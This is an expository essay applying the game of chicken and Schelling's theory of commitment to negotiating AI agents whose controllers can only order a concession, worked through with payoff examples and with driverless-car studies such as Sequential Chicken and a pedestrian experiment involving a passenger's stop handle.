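# Chicken and brinkmanship against an agent whose controllers can only back down

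## Chicken, commitment and the controller who can only call an agent off

Chicken is a model of confrontation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two sides head towards a disaster. Either can avert it by yielding, but each would rather the other did. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves is the "chicken". Brinkmanship means pushing such a confrontation closer to disaster in the hope that the other side will yield first.

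In one variant of the game, a side sends an agent, a person or machine that acts on its behalf, with orders to hold firm. The agent's controllers can override it to make it give way, but not to make it hold firm or ask for more. The opposing side, or counterparty, knows what the controllers can and cannot do.

A purchasing department could end up in this position without much thought. As *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, once a firm authorises an agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to bargain for it, the agent's offers and concessions determine the terms of the contract. Suppose the firm tells its agent to insist on a low price and gives a manager only one button, which accepts the supplier's latest offer. The supplier, which knows about the button, can bargain with the agent, which will not move, or wait for the manager, who might. The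 firm may therefore turn out to be a very soft negotiator, despite its agent's tough instructions.

### The game

Holding means driving straight, and giving way means swerving. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | −90, −90 (crash) | 10, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

The units are arbitrary, but the ranking matters: winning beats a shared retreat, a shared retreat beats losing, and losing beats a crash. It also matters that the loss from a crash is much larger than the prize.

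A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. Chicken has two of these in pure moves, that is, without randomising. In one, A holds and B swerves. B gets 0 and would get −90 by holding, while A gets 10 and would get 5 by swerving, so neither has a reason to change. In the other, B holds and A swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to swerve gets 10 by holding and only 5 by swerving.

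There is also an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Suppose B holds with probability p. A then averages 10(1 − p) − 90p by holding and 5(1 − p) by giving way. The two are equal when p is 1/19, or about 5%. If both sides hold that often, they crash about once in 361 meetings, and each averages about 4.7. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which sets loss-averse, human-like players against AI agents in several classic games, has the same pattern of two pure equilibria and one mixed, but its payoffs are different, so the mixing probability is nine in ten.

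The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, but one side can determine it by becoming visibly unable to yield. If B knows that A cannot swerve, B can either swerve and get 0 or drive on and get −90, so B swerves. A then gets 10, rather than the 4.7 it would have expected from randomising. B could do the same to A, so each wants to become unable to yield before the other does. The standard example is a driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the car in full view of the other driver. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses this example in discussing a possible arms race among AI assistants over the commitments they can make and carry out.

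### Schelling's case for closing the exit

Throwing away the wheel is a commitment, a visible step that removes one's own options or makes them less attractive in order to change how others behave. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls a commitment device "hard" if it removes options and "soft" if it only changes the incentives for choosing among them.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why either kind works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which begins with a puzzle about haggling. Any price between the least a seller would take and the most a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. At any such price, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it. Argument alone therefore gives them no place to stop, but they do stop when one of them loses the ability to concede more.

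Schelling argues that weakness in bargaining is often strength, and that freedom may be only "freedom to capitulate". For example, a buyer might want to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will pay no more than $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows it is not true. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

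An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay no more than $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot exceed his authority, and the seller learns all this. The agent's bargaining position is strong because nobody can change his instructions in time. A messenger has the same advantage if he carries an offer so far from home that new orders cannot reach him before the deadline. American officials also have it when they negotiate under a law that Congress will not reconvene to amend.

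If the directors could telephone the agent to raise its limit but not lower it, the seller would have a reason to refuse $16,000 and wait for the call, even though the agent is exactly as stubborn as before. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and warn that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet then only moves the haggling to the third party, which helps the buyer if the third party is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. An agent's controllers are usually easy to reach, and they have a strong reason to concede because a crash would hurt them. Schelling argued several times in the essay that an available "out" weakens the commitment of the party that has it, and that a loophole the other side can see makes a threat less believable. He observed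 that someone who visibly carries explosives may deter an assailant better by having no control over them.

Ten years later Schelling applied the argument to war in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An enemy who thinks you would run if he kept coming, and who can see a bridge behind you, may keep coming until only your flight can prevent a clash. If you burn the bridge, he has to decide what to do about an opponent who can only fight, whatever that opponent would prefer. The American defence department at the time liked having many "options" for responding to an enemy. Schelling thought this a good principle, but added a contrary one, that "certain options are an embarrassment". When deterrence fails, he wrote, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option that the defender had neglected to get rid of.

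Schelling's example is Berlin. Western troops occupied a sharply bounded part of the city and could not leave it gracefully, and the Soviet Union did not cross the boundary. The West's obligation to Berlin as a whole was vague enough to allow a lenient reading, and the Wall went up. Schelling suggested that it might never have gone up if the West had been obliged to knock it down by force. This is plausible, but it is a guess about Soviet motives, and much of his evidence consists of similar guesses. He had warned in 1956 that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate use of the tactic from an instinctive or accidental one.

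In Schelling's oldest example, the Greek commander Xenophon faces an attack he had not sought and places his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. Xenophon's own account, in *Anabasis*, differs a little. His column was advancing on a Persian force when it halted at a large ravine. Sophaenetus, the eldest of the generals, thought that crossing it was not even worth discussing. Xenophon wanted to cross and fight with the ravine behind them. He wanted the enemy to find every road easy for retreat, and his own soldiers to learn from the ground that "there is no safety for us except in victory". So he was moving to attack, and he wanted the ravine to impress his own side. A closed exit can therefore work in two ways. It changes the enemy's calculation, and it steadies those who would otherwise be tempted to retreat. Controllers who can only call their agent off have an open exit, which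 the counterparty can see and which they can be tempted to use.

Commitment is still risky. A commitment that the other side does not know about is, as Schelling put it, a needless surrender of flexibility. Both sides can also commit at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a society where a certain form of words is absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible promises. If they were bargaining over a house, the sale would fall through, and in chicken each player would get −90.

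### Three ways to build an override

One reason for controllers to keep some power over their agent is the danger that both sides will commit to standing firm. Controllers could keep no power, the power to make the agent either yield or stand firm, or only the power to make it yield.

Without an override, nobody can stop the agent from doing what it set out to do. Governments have come close to this on purpose. A footnote in Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, to assume that any order to stop was false, and to go on resisting whatever the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier to treat any indication that the country would not fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the purpose was probably discipline and morale. But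 an invader who knew of such orders would gain nothing by frightening the cabinet, because the army would ignore it. Schelling added that such arrangements can be quite dangerous.

A two-way override lets the controllers make the agent either give way or hold firm. Most human negotiators work under something similar, since a client can call and tell them to accept an offer or refuse it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain for a user over matters such as refunds and medical bills, includes such an override. The simulated user sets one threshold for what the agent may accept alone and another for what it must ask about, and in 30% of the situations the user tightens these instructions partway through. A counterparty who faces a two-way override is really bargaining with the controllers through the agent.

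A concession-only override lets controllers make the agent give way, but not make it hold firm or demand more. Controllers who adopt it make a kind of binding commitment, because they give up one of their own options. By Schelling's reasoning, they give up the wrong one, because they can still back down.

The plainest reason to want such an arrangement is that controllers may care more about avoiding the crash than about winning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as a warning. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, and it left little chance of calling anything off once it had started. If an agent might misjudge the situation or meet another agent just as stubborn, a way to stop it is very valuable. At −90 for a crash and 10 for a win, preventing one crash makes up for nine lost prizes. But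 the power only helps if controllers use it. The same paper describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system, and decided to trust it.

The other reason concerns what the counterparty fears. A threat gives someone a choice only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will end the matter. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of a demand to move back a mile, which needs the promise that "I won't then try again for a second mile". Such a promise is hard to demonstrate in advance. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that strong states trying to coerce other states get their way only about a third of the time, and argues that the targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply. *Damned If They Do, Damned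 If They Don't* (2024) argues that the steps that make a threat more credible also make the assurance less credible. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of an assurance to a state's power and its reputation for restraint.

A concession-only override gives the supplier a different reason for trust, which is that the controllers are unable to demand more. Once a supplier has settled with the purchasing agent, the manager cannot treat the signed terms as a sign of weakness and send the agent back for more, as the manager might under a two-way override. This assurance is incomplete because the agent's original instructions might already tell it to seek further concessions. The controllers could stop it, but the supplier could not be sure that they would. Still, the design increases assurance and weakens the threat, which is the reverse of what the driver without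 a steering wheel does.

Whether it helps controllers to be able to call an agent off depends on how the counterparty responds to knowing they can. In October 1962 the American navy blockaded Cuba while Soviet freighters were on their way there. Schelling observed that if the ships had been beyond recall, the blockade would only have been preparation for an inevitable clash. But Moscow could reach them by radio, so Washington could leave the decision to Moscow, and the ships turned back. The possibility of recall made the pressure worth applying and also kept the two navies from fighting. However, Moscow could also have ordered the freighters to continue. Controllers who can only call an agent off lack that second power, so the counterparty has less to fear from pressing them. The open question is when a visible way out invites pressure that the other side would not otherwise have risked,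 and when the crash is bad enough, or the controllers' intervention doubtful enough, to deter that pressure.

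## One confrontation: how an override changes the best reply in chicken

A single confrontation can be solved exactly. Side A sends an agent with orders to hold. Side B, the counterparty, sees the agent coming and decides whether to hold or give way. If B gives way, A wins. If B holds, A's controllers try to make the agent give way before the crash, and they succeed with probability q, the reliability of their override.

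The calculations below are worked examples using the earlier chicken payoffs: 10 for winning, 5 each for a shared retreat, 0 for losing, and −90 for a crash. They show how the parts of the problem are related and don't measure any real dispute.

### The counterparty's calculation

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last move. By the time the controllers have to act, B has already held. A concession now gives them 0 and a crash gives them −90, so they will always want to concede. Their courage therefore has little to do with q, which is the chance that they notice the danger, agree on what to do and get an order through to an agent that obeys it, all in time.

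B can work this out too. Giving way gives B 0 for certain. Holding gives B 10 with probability q and −90 with probability 1 − q, which averages 100q − 90. That is more than 0 when q is above 0.9. In general, B should hold when

q > (lose − crash) / (win − crash),

where all three payoffs are B's own. The top of the fraction is how much worse a crash is for B than backing down. The bottom is the whole distance from B's worst outcome to its best.

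| Worked example: B's payoff from a crash | B holds if q is above |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.5 |
| −90 | 0.9 |
| −990 | 0.99 |

If a crash is no worse for B than a win is good, B will hold against any override that works more than half the time. If a crash is 99 times as bad as a win is good, B needs to be 99% sure that the override will work. If the override works 95% of the time, B will therefore hold in the first case but not in the second. The prospect of a terrible crash does protect controllers who have a visible way out, but only if B has some doubt that they can use it. When q is exactly 1, B holds however bad the crash would be, because it will never happen.

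Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reached the same threshold from the threatener's side. He valued complying at 0, defying the threat and getting away with it at 1, and being punished at −X. The threat then works only if the chance of carrying it out is above 1/(1 + X). Dividing the standard chicken payoffs by 10 gives X = 9, so the chance of a crash must be above 10%, and q must be below 90%.

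Schelling also explained how a threat can be credible even if its maker would never choose to carry it out. The final decision has to be partly out of the maker's hands. Otherwise, someone who says that they "may" act usually admits that they have kept the choice, and their opponent can guess how they will use it. Schelling was thinking of nuclear alerts, which might start a war that neither government wanted. An override that fails one time in five creates the same kind of risk on a smaller scale, because B knows that the controllers would press the button but worries that it won't work.

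In the standard example, a commitment that the controllers can reverse eight times out of ten still deters B completely. One that they can reverse nineteen times out of twenty doesn't deter B at all, and it leaves the controllers worse off than if they had never made it. Introductory accounts of commitment tend to miss this possibility. According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, a teaching text, a commitment must be irreversible, and a reversible one leaves the game as if nobody had made it.

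### The cost of an override that nearly always works

The controllers' average payoff depends on B's reply. Below the threshold, B gives way and they get 10. Above it, B holds, and they get 0 when the override works and −90 when it fails, for an average of −90(1 − q).

| Worked example: q | B's reply | Chance of a crash | Controllers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no override) | gives way | 0 | 10 |
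| 0.5 | gives way | 0 | 10 |
| 0.89 | gives way | 0 | 10 |
| 0.91 | holds | 9% | −8.1 |
| 0.95 | holds | 5% | −4.5 |
| 0.99 | holds | 1% | −0.9 |
| 1 | holds | 0 | 0 |

If an engineer improves the override's reliability from 0.89 to 0.91, the controllers' payoff falls by 18.1. Further improvements recover some of the loss, but even a perfect override only brings their payoff to 0, which is 10 less than they would get without an override.

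This happens because q affects both whether there is a standoff and how often a standoff ends in a crash. Once a standoff has begun, a more reliable override always makes a crash less likely. But B gives way when q is below 0.9, so the controllers never need the override. Just above 0.9 they need it every time, and it fails almost one time in ten. By comparison, when both drivers randomised, they crashed about once in 361 meetings.

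B gains very little by holding. At q = 0.91 it averages 1, compared with 0 for giving way, while the two sides' total payoff falls from 10 to −7.1.

*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) finds a related effect in ordinary markets. It studies a leader, such as a firm with a temporary monopoly, that can narrow its range of future actions before a follower responds but can't necessarily commit to a single action. If the available ranges are unbroken intervals that don't overlap, the leader gets at least the lowest payoff it could get with no power to commit. With other ranges, it can get less than that. In one example, the leader must choose between a band of low outputs and everything outside that band. In one of the two equilibria, it picks the low band because it expects to do even worse with the alternative. By the paper's profit formula, it then earns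 about 0.08, compared with 0.12 if it had no power to commit and 0.40 if it could commit to an exact output.

In both the duopoly and the override, a little commitment is worse than none. A perfect override leaves A with no commitment and a payoff of 0, while an override at 0.91 leaves a 9% commitment, which is too weak to deter B but strong enough to hurt both sides. The resemblance is only partial, because nobody crashes in the duopoly, and the leader loses because of what both firms expect to happen next.

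So far B has known q exactly. In practice B acts on its estimate of the override's reliability, but the crash rate depends on the true value. Suppose B believes that the override works 95% of the time, when it really works 60% of the time. B holds, the two sides crash 40% of the time, and the controllers average −36. If B had known the true figure, it would have given way and avoided any crash. An override with an exaggerated reputation is therefore more dangerous than a mediocre one that its owners describe honestly. The controllers do best with an excellent override that B believes to be poor, but they would lose that advantage if they convinced B of its true reliability.

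B may also fail to make the best reply. Schelling allowed for this with a second probability, P, that the threat fails whatever its size. The message may not arrive, or the opponent may have lost the ability to comply or may want something different from what everyone supposed. As long as q is below the threshold, the controllers then average 10(1 − P) − 90P(1 − q). If P is 5%, they average 5 with no override and about 9 with q at 0.89. Once P passes 10%, an agent that nobody can stop gives them a negative average payoff, while the one with the override still gives them a positive one.

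Schelling concluded from this that the best threat is one that barely works. For controllers, that would mean making the override as reliable as they can while keeping it under 0.9. This leaves them little margin for error. If winning is worth 12 to B instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.88, and an override set at 0.89 to avoid a confrontation would provoke one.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, on nuclear first strikes, Ellsberg (1960) defined the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He also considered the size of the gap between an opponent's two options, because events can wipe out a small gap. Measuring this gap can help show the danger in the chicken example, where the gap in favour of giving way is 90 − 100q. It falls from 40 at q = 0.5 to 1 at q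 = 0.89.

A higher q is better if the main worry is that B will hold by accident, but a lower q is safer if the worry is that someone has misjudged B's payoffs. Schelling saw this, noting that if opponents differ in how much they mind the punishment, a bigger threat works on more of them. Since hardly anyone could measure either q or an opponent's payoffs to the second decimal place, tuning an override to 0.89 is probably not practical. The more realistic choice is between an override that plainly might fail and one that almost never does, and the second kind has to be very reliable before it stops being the worst option.

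### One-way and two-way overrides

In ordinary chicken, controllers do no better with a two-way override, which can also order the agent to hold, than with one that can only make it back down. Suppose both kinds of override work every time, and the controllers act after seeing what B has done. If B holds, they concede, because they prefer 0 to −90. If B gives way, they let the agent hold, because they prefer 10 to 5. With either override, B therefore gets 10 by holding and 0 by giving way, so B holds and the controllers get 0.

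Schelling described a firm commitment as equivalent to moving first. An agent that nobody can stop gives A the first move, and a perfect override of either kind takes it away. Moving second helps in many games because you can see what the other player has done, but in chicken it is a disadvantage, because once you know the other car won't swerve, your best reply is to swerve.

The concession-only override also restricts the controllers less than it appears to. If the agent already has orders to hold, the controllers can simply leave those orders in place. The restriction matters only if the agent has orders to give way, because then the controllers cannot make it hold.

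That loss can be an advantage. Suppose B gets only 4 from winning but still gets 5 if both sides retreat. A supplier might have these preferences if it hopes to keep a customer and would rather compromise than win. B's payoffs are then no longer strictly those of chicken, although A's still are. Suppose also that A's agent has orders to give way.

Under a concession-only override, B can safely give way too, because the agent will retreat and its controllers can't stop it. Each side then gets 5, whereas B would get only 4 by holding.

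Under a two-way override, if B gives way, the controllers will order the agent to hold, because that gives them 10 instead of 5, and B will get 0. B expects this, so it holds, the controllers concede, and A gets 0 and B gets 4. Both sides would have been better off if the controllers had lacked the power to harden.

| Worked example | Agent's orders | Override (always works) | B's reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
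|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chicken | hold | concession-only | holds | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary chicken | hold | two-way | holds | 0 | 10 |
| B prefers a shared retreat | give way | concession-only | gives way | 5 | 5 |
| B prefers a shared retreat | give way | two-way | holds | 0 | 4 |
| B prefers a shared retreat | hold | concession-only | holds | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, the agent has orders to hold, so the controllers can exploit a B that gives way simply by leaving the agent alone. B therefore doesn't trust them and holds, which lowers the controllers' payoff by 5. The design reassures B only if the override is one-way and the orders are mild.

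A small literature covers players who give up some of their own moves. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, analysed games in which each player first commits to a subset of their strategies and then chooses from it. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, let two players rule out actions gradually over several rounds, and worked out every outcome the players could reach this way. The supplier is in the situation that Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, where a player can do better by ruling out a threat because the others will cooperate once it is gone.

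As they also point out, it doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so no one-sided promise will produce mutual cooperation. Ordinary chicken has the same problem. If A gives up the power to hold, a B that prefers 10 to 5 will hold and get 10.

Zhu and colleagues propose conditional commitments instead. In their protocol, each AI agent proposes an action, all of them see the proposals, and the proposals bind only if everyone accepts. Otherwise each agent chooses freely. Two ordinary chicken players could use this to agree that both will retreat, because each would get 5, while the randomised game that might follow a refusal is worth only about 4.7. But if B knows that A's agent has a perfect override, B expects 10 from refusing. A's controllers then have little to offer that B couldn't get by driving straight on,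 so the override weakens them in negotiating a truce as well as in the confrontation.

### Who has the last clear chance

These results all depend on who can still turn aside when the other no longer can. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Before a collision, there is a period when either party could prevent it, then sometimes a period when only one could, and finally a period when neither could. The law holds the party that had the last clear chance responsible. In strategy, Schelling observed, that party often loses because it has to give way.

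Suppose B needs three seconds to swerve, and A's controllers need one second to override the agent and make it swerve. From three seconds to one second before impact, only the controllers can prevent the crash, so B can keep driving straight and leave the swerve to them. If the controllers instead need eight seconds, only B can prevent the crash from eight seconds to three seconds before impact, so B has to swerve. In both cases the slower side wins, provided both sides know how slow it is.

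Schelling's own example is a protester who lies down in front of a bulldozer. If the machine can stop faster than the protester can get up, then at some point only the driver can prevent bloodshed, and from then on the threat is entirely believable, even if the protester is no braver than the driver. Schelling also repeats a story about the Soviet leader Khrushchev, who liked to say that nobody wanted a war over Berlin. When someone reminded him that this applied to him as well, he replied that the West was the side that would have to cross a frontier.

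Real controllers seldom know which chance to intervene will be their last. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) analyse this situation in *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games*. Two players each prepare a move, get opportunities to change it at random moments, and play whatever they have prepared when a deadline arrives. In games like chicken, with two equilibria that favour different players, there is almost always only one outcome if the players have long enough before the deadline. That outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise. Players use the possibility that they won't get another opportunity to revise as a form of commitment.

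In a simplified version, both agents start with orders to hold, and a concession is final. A's controllers get a chance to make their agent concede twice a minute on average, and B's get one once a minute. Close to the deadline, either side would take any chance to concede, because the other might not get one. Earlier, it can be better to wait in the hope that the other side concedes first. With the standard payoffs, B prefers to wait whenever more than about 53 seconds remain, since A will probably have an opportunity to concede. A would prefer to wait only if more than about 67 seconds remained and B were still willing to concede in the meantime, but B won't concede that early. A's best policy is therefore to concede at its first opportunity, so its controllers lose because they get more frequent chances to back down.

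The general result holds only if each side can see what the other has prepared and their opportunities to act come at different moments. If A's controllers cannot tell whether B has given way, B's preparations put no pressure on them. The result also does not cover confrontations with no deadline, in which each side loses more with every extra minute of waiting.

### Closing the override window early

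If controllers lose because they can intervene last, one remedy is an override that shuts off while B still has time to swerve. The period in which it works is the override window. In the example with seconds, B needs three seconds to swerve, so the window might close five seconds before impact. After that, the controllers can no longer override the agent, so B has the last clear chance and gives way. The controllers get 10 instead of 0.

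The timing of the window's close does matter. If it closes two seconds before impact, B has already passed its own last chance to back down, so B can still hold and count on the controllers to concede just in time. If it closes 3.1 seconds before impact, B has a tenth of a second to notice and react. If it closes thirty seconds before, B has plenty of time, but nobody can stop an agent that has made a mistake during that last half minute.

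Closing the window works in a game where B always replies correctly. If B might not, the controllers have given up their protection at the point when they are most likely to discover that they need it. B may not have seen the agent, its controls may have jammed, or it may have committed itself without anyone on A's side noticing. If B fails to give way with probability P, a closed window gives A an average of 10 − 100P. That is 8 with a 2% chance of failure, 5 with 5%, and 0 with 10%. A perfect override also gives 0, but without any crashes, so closing the window gives the controllers a better average when B fails less than one time in ten.

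But closing the window gains the two sides nothing in total. With a perfect override, B gets 10 and A gets 0. With a closed window and no mistakes, A gets 10 and B gets 0. The total is 10 either way, and the closed window only adds the chance of a crash. If B fails to give way 5% of the time, A averages 5 and B averages −4.5, so the total falls to 0.5. Passengers and others who might be hurt in a crash but have no share in the prize get only the danger. A regulator and a negotiator could therefore agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to close the window.

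Schelling also pointed out that a threat can end in disaster even when the other side complies. In his example, a hitchhiker holds a driver at gunpoint. The driver speeds up until a fatal accident becomes a real possibility, and refuses to slow down unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He can't make this threat without starting to carry it out, so even if the hitchhiker gives in at once, the car may leave the road before he has thrown the gun away. There is a similar interval once the override window has closed, because the controllers can no longer intervene while B is giving way. If there is a 2% chance of a crash in that interval, A's average payoff falls from 10 to 8.

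If the controllers closed the window for bargaining but reopened it to rescue a B that can't swerve, B could gain 10 by pretending that it can't. The controllers would need evidence that B couldn't fake, and they would need it within seconds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues more generally that the ability of AI systems to commit themselves credibly helps parties who don't trust each other to cooperate. But it can also remove any recourse when the stakes are high, and it makes extortion and brinkmanship easier.

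Closing the window also does nothing unless B knows about it. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player's view of that move is even slightly unreliable. With an override, the reasoning might be that if B is already confident that A has closed its window, B will treat any sign that it is still open as an error and give way anyway. A can then quietly keep the override as insurance and still win. B can follow this reasoning too, so it has grounds to suspect that the window is open whatever it sees. The result is about an idealised game and doesn't mean that visible commitments never work, but it suggests that an announcement from the controllers, or a light on the agent's dashboard, would be poor evidence. B would want something that it could inspect for itself and that the controllers couldn't secretly undo.

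B may also have an override, and can use the same remedy. Suppose both agents have orders to hold and both sets of controllers must decide whether to close their windows. If only A closes, A gets 10 and B gets 0. If only B closes, the payoffs are reversed. If neither closes, they play the original contest, worth about 4.7 to each. If both close, each gets −90. These are the payoffs of chicken again, with 4.7 in place of 5, but the two sides now play it before the agents set off.

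## Driverless vehicles, pedestrians and the safety operator's stop handle

A pedestrian at a crosswalk and an approaching driver play a mild, everyday form of chicken, in which whoever gives way has to wait. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to analyze what happens when a computer is driving. The paper was published online in October 2016 and in print in March 2018.

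In the model, a pedestrian who faces a human driver gives way. Under American law the driver should yield, but Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that hardly anyone enforces this, and that in most places people who insist on their right to cross are risking their lives. Few drivers want to hit anyone, but some are drunk or distracted, and the pedestrian has far more to lose, so even a small doubt about whether the driver will stop is enough to make the pedestrian wait. Suppose being hit is a million times as bad for the pedestrian as waiting one second. By the earlier threshold for q, stepping out to save ten seconds is then worthwhile only if the driver will stop more than 99,999 times in 100,000.

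When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in the game of chicken with a self-driving car, the pedestrian crossed and the car waited. The pedestrian knows that the car is sober and attentive and will obey the law. Nobody has to override the car, because it is already programmed to concede. For the pedestrian, this is equivalent to an override that can only make the car concede and always works. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post about his paper, Millard-Ball (2016) observed that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, and that autonomous vehicles are incapable of this.

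The prediction holds only if the car can see the pedestrian and is going slowly enough to stop in time. Pedestrians must also know which cars are driverless. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, people who can't tell may keep waiting as they do now, and this uncertainty could last as long as both kinds of car share the streets.

If these conditions hold, Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to cross wherever they like "with impunity". Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars might cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. Passengers' journeys would be slow as a result. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the ride to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

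### The freezing robot and Sequential Chicken

Roboticists call the extreme case the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that is too cautious makes little or no progress through a space it shares with people. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) traces the term to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause, and points out that if every pedestrian exploits a vehicle that always yields, the vehicle will get nowhere in a busy area.

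People seem to have taken milder advantage of a driverless minibus that researchers ran on a commuter route for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) report in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that once local people had learned the bus would stop for any obstacle, pedestrians and other vehicles regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did this for fun while the passengers were trying to get to work.

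*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) proposed a model called Sequential Chicken to find out how a vehicle could avoid this. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point along two lines of squares, as in a board game. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move two squares (fast) or one (slow). They can't steer around each other, and they signal only through their positions. Both lose utility if they are delayed, and much more if they crash.

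The solution starts at the end and works backwards. Suppose each player is three squares from the crossing point, and they crash if both are on that point or one square short of it. If both go fast, they crash. If both go slow, each is two squares away, and any next move puts both in the crash zone. They are safe only if one goes fast and the other goes slow. This is why, as Camara and colleagues remark, two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones. The players are identical and can't agree on who should go first, so each chooses more or less at random. If delay hardly matters compared with a crash, they crash about half the time.

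Suppose each is four squares away. If both go slow, they reach the three-square position, whose value is known. If both go fast, they reach the two-square position, which is hopeless. The best odds for this turn follow from those values, and the same calculation then gives the odds for five squares, six and so on. In the worked example, the chance of a crash is one in three from four squares, one in five from five and one in 55 from ten. Starting further away helps because each turn gives the players another chance to choose differently, and once they do, the one in front goes first.

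If the players also care about their time, they have a reason to go fast while they are still far apart. So in the full solution, each is unlikely to yield at first and more likely to yield as they get closer. But the chance that neither yields never falls to zero. The car must keep a small probability of driving on, which deters the pedestrian just as an unreliable override does.

No carmaker could openly program a car to hit people occasionally. Camara and colleagues suggest replacing the crash with smaller, more frequent penalties, such as sounding the horn or spraying people with water. Driving uncomfortably close might also work. These penalties have to be real, even if they are only unpleasant, because a bluff may not last. One developer proposed making the car lurch safely towards anyone in its way, but Hansen, writing in an editor's letter, expects pedestrians to learn quickly that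 the threat is idle.

### An experiment with a stop handle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested Sequential Chicken on a real, small self-driving car with room for one passenger. Whenever the car and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the model determined whether the car continued at full speed or slowed to half speed. Full speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace, so the researchers slowed the pedestrians to match by having them take small steps and put one foot on each floor tile.

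The researchers had also hidden pedestrians from the software that would normally stop the car at an obstacle. To prevent a collision, they relied on the passenger, who held down a "dead man's handle" throughout the drive. Letting go cut the power to the motors at once. The handle could stop the car but not make it press on, so it was an almost pure concession-only override. The participants knew about it because their printed instructions said that a safety passenger would abort the crossing if they were at risk.

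Unlike the counterparty in the earlier examples, though, a pedestrian who forced an emergency stop lost, because under the instructions the pedestrian then counted as "dead" and failed the crossing.

Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, or 540 in all. In these crossings the researchers recorded 572 conflict states, moments at which the pedestrian and the car were on course to meet. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them and the car in 43%. These shares are not a good measure of who has the natural advantage, because the researchers were trying to keep the contests close. They started the car nearer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and further back after a pedestrian lost.

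The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when a crash counted as a loss of only 3 seconds of their time. Taken literally, this means they would accept a one-in-three chance of a crash to save one second. Soni and Fox had expected a real collision to count as a loss of something like millions of seconds, and had programmed the car to treat a crash as a loss of 100 seconds.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops. All the pedestrians involved told the researchers that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if there had been no handle.

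This is the most direct evidence here that people press harder against a machine when they know that someone can stop it, but it consists of only three stops in 540 crossings, or about one in 180. The pedestrians explained their behaviour afterwards, and may have preferred to call it a test rather than a misjudgement. No comparison group crossed in front of a car that had no handle, so nobody knows how many people would have behaved the same way. In the other crossings, almost every pedestrian who reached the collision zone at the same time as the car gave way, although they all knew about the handle too.

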